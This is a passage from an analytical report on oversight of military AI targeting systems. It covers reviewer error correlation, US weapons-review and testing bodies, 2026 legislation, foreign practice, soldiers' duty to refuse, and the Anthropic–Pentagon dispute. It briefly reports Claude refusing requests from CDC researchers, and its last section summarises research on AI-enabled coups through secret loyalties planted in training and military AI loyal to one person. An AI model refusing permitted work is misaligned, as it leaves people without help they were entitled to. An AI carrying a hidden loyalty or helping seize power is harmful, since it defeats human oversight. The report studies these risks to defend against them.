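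Two reviewers who rely on each other may each make less effort, which can easily cancel the benefit of having a second one. If each catches only 50% of false flags, together they catch 75% even if their errors are independent, which is fewer than one reviewer working alone who catches 80%. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who were supposed to confirm the identity of some helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them.

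Greater risk-taking could do even more harm on the coast. Suppose the navy installs a second classifier, requires both to agree, and feels safe enough to use the looser setting that flags 99% of hostile contacts and 20% of harmless ones. If the classifiers' errors were independent, the navy would get 9.8 correct flags and 7.6 false ones a day, better on both counts than with the original classifier alone. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would get 22.8 false flags a day, more than twice as many as with the original classifier.

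Bunn replies that Sagan has given a warning but has not shown that more guards would be a mistake. In one of Sagan's illustrations, each extra guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force never collapses, and if the multiplier is 0.95, it becomes almost fully effective. Nobody had published data on which figure was realistic. Bunn adds that a bigger force can use a two-person rule and survive one traitor, and that guards who think they can win are less likely to run away.

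Bunn is right that the answer depends on numbers that we cannot get from theory. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a guard force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation also depends on its assumptions. Bunn suggested measuring how guard forces of different sizes perform against mock attackers, which American nuclear sites already used in exercises.

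### What should differ between two checkers

Checkers fail together because of what they share, so a force that pays for a second one should decide what to make different.

| What differs | Errors it can separate | What the checkers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Glare, or a disguise that affects only one kind of signal | A storm, or software that merges the signals before either checker receives them |
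| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one collection | Types of vessel missing from both collections |
| Suppliers | Faults in one company's software | Public data, similar methods and the same specification |
| Reporting lines | Pressure from one commander to approve | The evidence on the screen |

Different sensors probably help the most, as they did in nuclear warning, because they can give the checkers different evidence. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and a fault in one method doesn't necessarily affect the others. Downer points out that even these methods are never perfectly independent, since moisture or violent shaking can damage several instruments at once.

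Different training data is the next best choice for a classifier. If one program learned from photographs of Mediterranean fishing boats and the other from photographs of boats on the navy's own coast, they should misjudge different vessels. Using different suppliers helps much less if both companies collected the same public images, as the results for language models suggest. A navy could ask where the training data came from before buying a second company's product.

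If two officers depend on the same commander for promotion, that commander's impatience can affect both. Separate reporting lines address this problem, which technology cannot fix. A reviewer from another command would require few extra resources, but would still need the original sensor data. Machines can also fail together when the same people maintain them. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, one maintenance team checked all three engines and left the seals off the oil lines of each, and several engines failed in flight.

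The navy can measure whether any of this has worked. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to estimate how often checkers share mistakes. The navy can collect these in peacetime, when almost every contact is harmless and a radio call or a patrol boat can usually confirm it. With 190 harmless contacts a day, two independent classifiers would agree on about 14 false alarms in a month, and two with a correlation of 0.5 would agree on about 150. Such a trial could quickly expose a serious overlap, but it could not prove that two nearly perfect systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish this at very high levels of reliability. The navy would also have to repeat the trial with crews trying to deceive both classifiers.

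## Which public bodies can review, test or stop a system?

Even if a navy measures how often its software makes mistakes, it still decides for itself how many to accept. Other public bodies can challenge that decision, some before the navy buys the system and some only after the system has killed someone. The checks below are from the United States, which has published more about its arrangements than most countries, and are listed in roughly the order they apply to a weapon.

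| Check | Who decides | What they can block | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | Lawyers in the armed services and the Pentagon | Purchase or use of an unlawful weapon | Service leaders and the Pentagon's general counsel |
| Senior approval | Three top officials, at each of two stages | Development, then use, of an autonomous weapon | The defence secretary |
| Operational testing | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | A poor test plan, and full production until the director has reported | The defence secretary and Congress |
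| Rules of engagement | The president, the defence secretary and commanders | Any use, place or mode of operation | The chain of command |
| Legal advice on targets | The commander, whom military lawyers advise | A strike, if the commander accepts the advice | The chain of command |
| Incident investigation | An officer whom a commander appoints, or an inspector general | Nothing directly | The commander, or the defence secretary and Congress |
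| Legislature | Congress | Spending, and any use that it bans by law | Voters |
| Courts | Judges and military juries | Very little, though they can punish individuals | Higher courts |

Most of these people work for the defence secretary. Unlike most of the others, the testing director and the Pentagon's inspector general also have a legal duty to report to Congress.

### Legal review of new weapons

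Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The United States and Israel have not, but the US armed forces' own rules require a legal review of every new weapon.

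The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. For the coastal-defence software, the answer depends on how the navy uses it. Half its flags are wrong, so a flag might justify sending out a patrol boat but not firing. A useful review would therefore set conditions on use. One review of a new rifle bullet may remain valid for decades, but the lawyers would have to review the software again whenever an update changed its errors.

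Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict they are. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" and so falls under the treaty. An armed force that thinks it does not could start using such software without a weapons review.

### Senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and with its latest public version dated January 2023, sets a further test for weapons with autonomous functions. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this does not require manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy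 the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

An officer who sends a loitering munition to spend half an hour looking for trucks could meet that standard. The directive sets no minimum time or level of knowledge, so the officials who review a weapon largely decide what "appropriate" means.

Senior US defense officials review the weapon twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the armed forces use it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman review it again. Among other things, the officials must consider whether the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, whether it will stop or request instructions.

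Many systems never reach these officials. Suppose the coastal-defence software belonged to the US Navy. If it only advised an officer, who then chose the target, it would need no senior approval. If it controlled a supervised gun that protected a crewed ship against a sudden attack by missiles or boats, the directive would exempt it. But if it sent out armed drones to sink any vessel it flagged, it would need both reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. That disagreement matters because the definition determines which weapons the officials review.

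The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Under a law for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, by which time the weapon may already be in use. The notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require a new notice if a waiver outlasts the estimate, and suggest that Congress require one.

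### Operational testing

The armed services carry out most of the trials that show how a weapon performs when ordinary crews use it. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own purchases. The director oversees mostly large programmes. For these, the director must approve the services' test plans, and full production cannot begin until the director has reported to Congress. The director cannot cancel a weapon, but reporting that it doesn't work makes it harder for Congress to keep funding it.

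Testing an AI system properly takes many trials. If each engagement has an independent chance *p* of failure, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is about 5%. Testers therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time. After 100 trials without a failure, they could rule out only failure rates above about 3% with the same confidence.

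These figures hold only if the trials resemble future fighting. An enemy who disguises boats would raise the true failure rate, and a software update could make the old trials irrelevant. The director's staff are meant to notice such problems when they examine a test plan, and a service that wants the weapon has less reason to look for them.

### Commanders, lawyers and investigators

Rules of engagement can prohibit the use of a weapon that has passed every review. The defence secretary approves the standing rules, and commanders can usually tighten them for their own forces. A fleet commander could forbid the coastal system from firing by itself, or allow it to fire only at objects that approach faster than any civilian craft. But a higher commander can later relax the rule, often in secret, without asking anyone outside the armed forces.

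Military lawyers advise on individual targets, and the commander decides. A lawyer who thinks a strike is unlawful can take the matter to more senior lawyers, and a commander who ignores their advice risks prosecution. This check works best when senior lawyers feel free to object. In February 2025 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks.

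When a strike goes wrong, a commander usually appoints an officer, often from the same forces, to investigate. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military leaders defended the strike until journalists traced the victims. An Air Force inspector general then found mistakes but no violation of the law. According to a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon later had to investigate a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children.

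Investigators from outside the force can ask harder questions. After the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, a British board of inquiry published its own account. It found that the Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, its rules of engagement and its crews' training contributed to the loss, and that the aircraft's identification equipment may also have been faulty. Britain could insist on answers because it was an ally and had lost two airmen. The families of foreign civilians who are killed rarely have a government with that access.

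### Courts and Congress

American courts seldom rule on military strikes. Families of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, because US law bars claims over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. The court gave the companies the same protection. The families received compensation only after Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the US government agreed to pay them $61.8 million.

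Courts-martial can convict a soldier of unlawful killing, but prosecutors must prove what the soldier knew or intended. Proving this is hard if the soldier approved a target because the software had recommended it and three colleagues had already approved it.

Congress has much more power, because it controls the Pentagon's budget and can turn Pentagon policy into law. On autonomous weapons, it has so far mostly asked for information. Besides notices of waivers, it requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Through these requirements, a few committees learn what the Pentagon has done, but the requirements do not restrict its actions.

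### New doctrine and a new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg reports that a new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

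Doctrine guides commanders and does not approve any particular weapon, so Directive 3000.09 still applied. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. This account of current practice need not contradict the chapter, which describes the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon had not released the document, and the latest public edition was from 2018.

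On 5 June President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review of that directive. By early December, no public report had confirmed the update. The Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it, but any changes remain unknown.

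The administration's memorandum sets terms for companies that supply AI, requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders responsible for lawful use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system that people can correct only after a mistaken strike could meet that definition, so the definition does not guarantee that anyone could intervene beforehand. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

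A planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who carries out the checks. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced that this manager's team would prepare a new command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets targets for choosing a commander by 7 January and beginning initial operations by 1 October 2027.

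It is not certain how much say Congress will have. Vincent writes that a new command must be authorised by law. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can establish one under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days. On that view, the Senate would still have to confirm the four-star commander, and some of the planned budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. The November memo provides for the defence secretary to delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

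The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing. A headquarters that trains crews, shapes purchases and tests weapons could find practical faults quickly. It would also have a strong incentive to pass the weapons it tests, because it would have been set up to put them into service.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, and the bills for 2027 would do more than request information. The Senate committee approved its draft in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft would write into law "appropriate levels of human judgment", the existing senior review and a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

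According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also defines human judgment more specifically. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop its use of force, and take manual control if its autonomous functions fail. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

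The repository could be especially useful because reports from the field reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, whereas a review before deployment can only estimate how often a system will fail. An investigator could use the records to establish whether the mistake was the software's or the officer's. Neither the repository nor the records is much use unless someone checks what a strike actually hit.

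A separate Senate bill, published by GovInfo, contains very similar duties but applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable". Operators would have to be able to intervene "when appropriate given system design", so a designer could leave out the means to stop a weapon and argue that the design made intervention inappropriate. A bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) is firmer, since it would require operators to retain a means to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. It would also have the defence secretary sort systems by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risk to personnel and civilians.

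The Senate committee's draft does not deal directly with the existing waivers. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether they would survive.

The House of Representatives passed a less detailed version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk reported. It would set up a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues add that the House committee's text gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The policy would have to include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force.

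None of this was law at the start of December 2026. On 14 July a Senate motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a final text. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled at the same time as defence spending, on which the parties remained far apart. If Congress did not finish before its term ended in early January, the new Congress would have to start over with a new bill.

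### Fewer testers, and software without a reviewer

The Senate draft would make the testing director responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The services could still run their trials, but far fewer people outside them would judge whether those trials were realistic.

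A House subcommittee's draft would create regional test centres and a central list of test sites, according to the House Armed Services Committee. More ranges would help developers who wait months for a slot, but the military would still need staff who can tell a service that its trial was too easy.

Software that only advises may face few checks to begin with. The software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's fast route for buying and updating software, requires documents on users' needs, cost, testing and cybersecurity, among other things, but none on human oversight. A programme manager could therefore complete all the paperwork for a targeting program without stating who will check its recommendations, how much time they will have or what other evidence they will see. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would withhold some funds until the Pentagon reports on the pathway and revises how it is used.

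Two other rules fill part of this gap. Since 8 September 2026, a person at the Pentagon must approve any change that AI makes to the safety-critical parts of a program, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This rule protects the code, but not the people the finished program might identify as targets. Congress has also ordered a standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework isn't due until June 2027 and the first assessments until January 2028. Only systems with at least 500 users a year must be assessed. Maven easily qualifies, but a program that 50 officers use to choose targets for a whole campaign would not.

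### Britain, China and Israel

The United Kingdom has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews, which the ministry does not publish. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American standard. *JSP 936*, a directive of November 2024, covers a broader range of military AI than Directive 3000.09, including software that is not a weapon. Each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI.

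British ministers answer to Parliament for these decisions. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons and urged the government to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, but it could not compel the government to agree.

British courts have been more willing than American ones to hear claims about military equipment. In 2003 a British tank in Iraq fired on another and killed two of its crew. Survivors and relatives argued that the Ministry of Defence had negligently failed to provide equipment to help crews identify friendly tanks. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed the claims to go to trial in *Smith v Ministry of Defence*. Someone could one day bring a similar claim that the ministry should have bought better software, though the claimants in *Smith* were British soldiers and their families, not foreign civilians.

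China is also bound by Article 36. In 2021 it published a position paper calling for weapons to remain under human control, but it has not published the procedure its lawyers use to review a weapon. According to state media summaries, military regulations that took effect in February 2022 require trials under combat conditions, followed by further assessment in service. In principle, that last step is a good idea for software that changes after purchase.

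In China, it is hard to find anyone who could block a system. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the same commission oversees the military courts and prosecutors. Testers may well report faults honestly, because the commission has good reason to want weapons that work. But if a fault endangered only foreign civilians, it is not obvious who would push to have it fixed.

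Israel has not joined the protocol and has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The Military Advocate General, the armed forces' chief lawyer, advises on the legality of weapons and targets, and takes legal guidance from the civilian attorney general rather than the chief of staff. The same officer decides whether to open a criminal investigation after a strike, and so may have to judge an attack that the office's own lawyers approved. Since 2014 a separate military team has gathered the facts about suspicious incidents, which reduces this conflict of interest, but the Military Advocate General still decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

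Israel's Supreme Court has gone further than American courts in setting conditions for strikes. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, it required well-founded information about each target's identity and activity, and an independent investigation afterwards. If the testimony about 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets is accurate, those reviews probably could not have met the first requirement. But the court can act only if someone brings a case with enough evidence, and the relevant records are usually secret.

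Britain, China, Israel and the United States all keep most individual reviews secret. They differ mainly in who can demand to see them. British and American legislators can ask questions and sometimes receive classified answers, Israeli judges can examine secret evidence, and China has no comparable body outside the leadership.

### Speed and independence

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, argues for faster approval on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument is strongest for defences against drones, because soldiers may die while approval is pending.

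Hegseth's memo of 28 September covers the review of counter-drone defences. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. Officials should grant temporary approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the system. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that Hegseth had reissued the guidance, so some details may have changed.

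Delay really is a cost, and a simple sum shows how it compares with the benefit of a review. If a fraction *q* of new systems have a serious fault that would kill *H* people, a review finds a share *s* of those faults, and each month of waiting costs *L* lives, then

lives saved by a review of *t* months = *qsH* − *Lt*.

Suppose that one new anti-drone gun in ten has a fault that would kill 50 people, and that drones kill one person a month at the base waiting for it. A three-month review that finds every fault saves 5 − 3 = 2 lives on average. A ten-day review that finds only half the faults saves 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2. If drones killed two people a month, the long review would lead to more deaths than it prevented, while the short one would still save lives on average.

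The result is very different for software that recommends targets in an offensive, such as Maven, so a rule designed for anti-drone guns would suit it poorly. An army that waits for such software can usually go on choosing targets by its older methods, so waiting does less harm. A fault might also kill people for months before anyone discovered it. If delay caused no deaths, the three-month review would save five lives and the ten-day review 2.5.

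The people who decide also don't suffer all the harm that their decisions can cause. A commander sees the soldiers who die before a gun is approved. The civilians a faulty targeting program would kill are mostly foreigners, and nobody in the approval process answers to them. This is a good reason for some reviewers to be independent of the buyer, because they at least have no stake in overlooking those deaths.

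Independent review need not take long. Congress could set the testing director a ten-day limit for reviewing urgent defences and provide enough staff to meet it. Temporary approval could let a base use the gun at once in a supervised mode, against drones only, while testers continued their work. The approval would need a firm end date, or it could become another open-ended waiver. Shortening the deadlines while dismissing reviewers makes little sense, because those who remain will have to approve systems they have barely examined.

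The September memo adds to that pressure by making approval easier than rejection. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. Requiring a signed explanation for approvals too would take a few minutes and would give later investigators a record of who judged the system safe and on what evidence.

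## Can a supplier, a soldier or the software refuse an order?

After every reviewer has approved a system, a wrongful order can still fail if whoever has to carry it out refuses. Armed forces have long expected soldiers to refuse in extreme cases. In 2026 an AI company would not let the Pentagon use its software for two purposes, and some researchers want developers to build refusal into the software.

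### The soldier's duty

American military law lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful, and those who disobey do so at their own risk. The presumption does not cover a manifestly unlawful order, one that a person of ordinary sense would recognise as criminal. Soldiers must refuse such an order, and if they obey it, they cannot use the order as a defence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule for war crimes and treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

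The best-known description of the test comes from an Israeli trial. On 29 October 1956, border police in the village of Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 Arab civilians who were coming home after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a black flag flies over a manifestly unlawful order. Police in neighbouring villages had the same order to shoot, but some of their officers let people go home.

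At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers. A few soldiers refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some fleeing civilians and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. His reports helped stop the killing, but by then most of the victims were dead.

The duty to refuse is narrow because it covers only "manifestly" unlawful orders. A soldier with seconds to decide rarely knows enough to judge whether a strike is disproportionate, and refusing a lawful order can mean prison. Even raising the subject can end a career, as it did for Harold Hering after he asked about launch orders. In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders, and President Trump called it seditious behaviour, punishable by death.

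Refusal has more effect when many people do it. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced him, a court sent him to prison, and his army went in without him. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit and several military commanders refused to take part, and the coup collapsed.

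An order that needs many people's cooperation gives each of them a chance to refuse, delay or report it. If each of *n* people would do so with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one person objects = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Suppose one person in 500 would object to a particular unlawful order. The chance of at least one objection is 98% among 2,000 people, but 4% among the 20 who did the same amount of targeting work with Maven in a demonstration. The exact figures mean little, because real people influence one another and commanders can ignore a lone objector, but the safeguard becomes much weaker on any plausible assumption. Adding more machines does not make up for this, because a thousand drones running the same model will respond to the same order in much the same way, and so are hardly more likely to produce a refusal than one drone.

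On the other hand, software does not panic or take revenge. Replacing soldiers with software could prevent some of the crimes soldiers commit on their own initiative, but it could also remove an obstacle to crimes leaders order.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

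In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

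On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

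Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

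Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, and that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. This is the government's strongest point, because an officer in combat cannot wait for a company to respond. Michael also cited an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

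The fear of sabotage had much weaker support. The government did not dispute that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not fit Anthropic. On 25 September, appeal judges in the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers manipulation by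 "any person".

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion matters for any software that can refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model not to perform certain tasks as "manipulating" it. The supplier's motive made no difference because the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal of requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California order, they had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malice.

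The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may use Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By early December there was no public report of a decision.

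Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day of the ban. The contract language it published allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the use of its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends on Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon can rewrite. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic's own limits were firmer on paper, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned from the news if an officer had broken them.

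### The White House's terms for suppliers

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

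As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers.

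The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the rule on ending contracts as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the rule's text is less clear. A contractual limit like Anthropic's does not let a company prevent anything, whereas training a model to refuse might. A refusal that the government had approved beforehand would be much easier to reconcile with the policy.

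Buying from several suppliers protects the armed forces if one company fails or withdraws. It also makes one supplier's refusal far less effective. If four companies can do the work, it can be prevented only if all four refuse, and each knows that a rival may take the contract.

### Who should decide on lawful uses?

Voters can replace a president and legislators can change the law, but the public cannot vote out a company's executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that makes itself indispensable and then keeps control over lawful military uses. A company's veto also will not always favour restraint, or the side one hopes will win. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian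 ships. Anyone who welcomes Anthropic's limits has to explain why Musk should not have had the same power.

In Anthropic's defence, sellers often state what their products are fit for. An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude without taking over military decisions. Amodei told the Pentagon that his limits came from knowing how the models fail, and Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If so, the limits on those two uses would have restricted the Pentagon little, unless officials expected disputes over what counted as surveillance or involvement.

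The argument from fitness is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Trials could settle whether Claude can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, because that is a fact about the product. How closely a state may watch its citizens is a political question, and a legislature has a better claim than a company to answer it. But the legislature has to act first, because "all lawful uses" adds no protection where no law sets a limit, and no American statute prohibits autonomous weapons.

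Whoever is right about the limits, the Pentagon went further in punishing Anthropic than it had to in order to get a willing supplier. It could have ended the contract and bought from OpenAI without barring every defence contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

### Software that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to obey a broad set of laws. An agent would follow its user's instructions only within those laws. They worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman" that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever this helps.

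They see the greatest danger in government, where AI agents that do not refuse orders would replace officials and soldiers who might have refused. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons, and to require evidence that an agent follows the law before it does high-stakes government work. One difficulty is that the law is often uncertain. The three appeal judges in Anthropic's case split over whether a single legal definition required malice, and the law of armed conflict prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive", a word that careful lawyers apply differently.

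In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case, a coup. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI could remove that need. The paper describes three routes. A head of state could deploy military AI that is loyal to one person. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty during training, which would stay hidden until the coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan the coup.

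Davidson and his co-authors recommend that model specifications and government contracts prohibit AI from assisting a coup, and that independent auditors check for secret loyalties. Security should also be tight enough to stop anyone from obtaining a version without these limits, and no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. They also want the armed forces to buy from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty cannot control the whole force. NSPM-11 includes the same measure, but the administration's aim is to prevent any supplier from withholding AI from the president. The measure could serve both aims, provided that the systems do not all derive from the same model.

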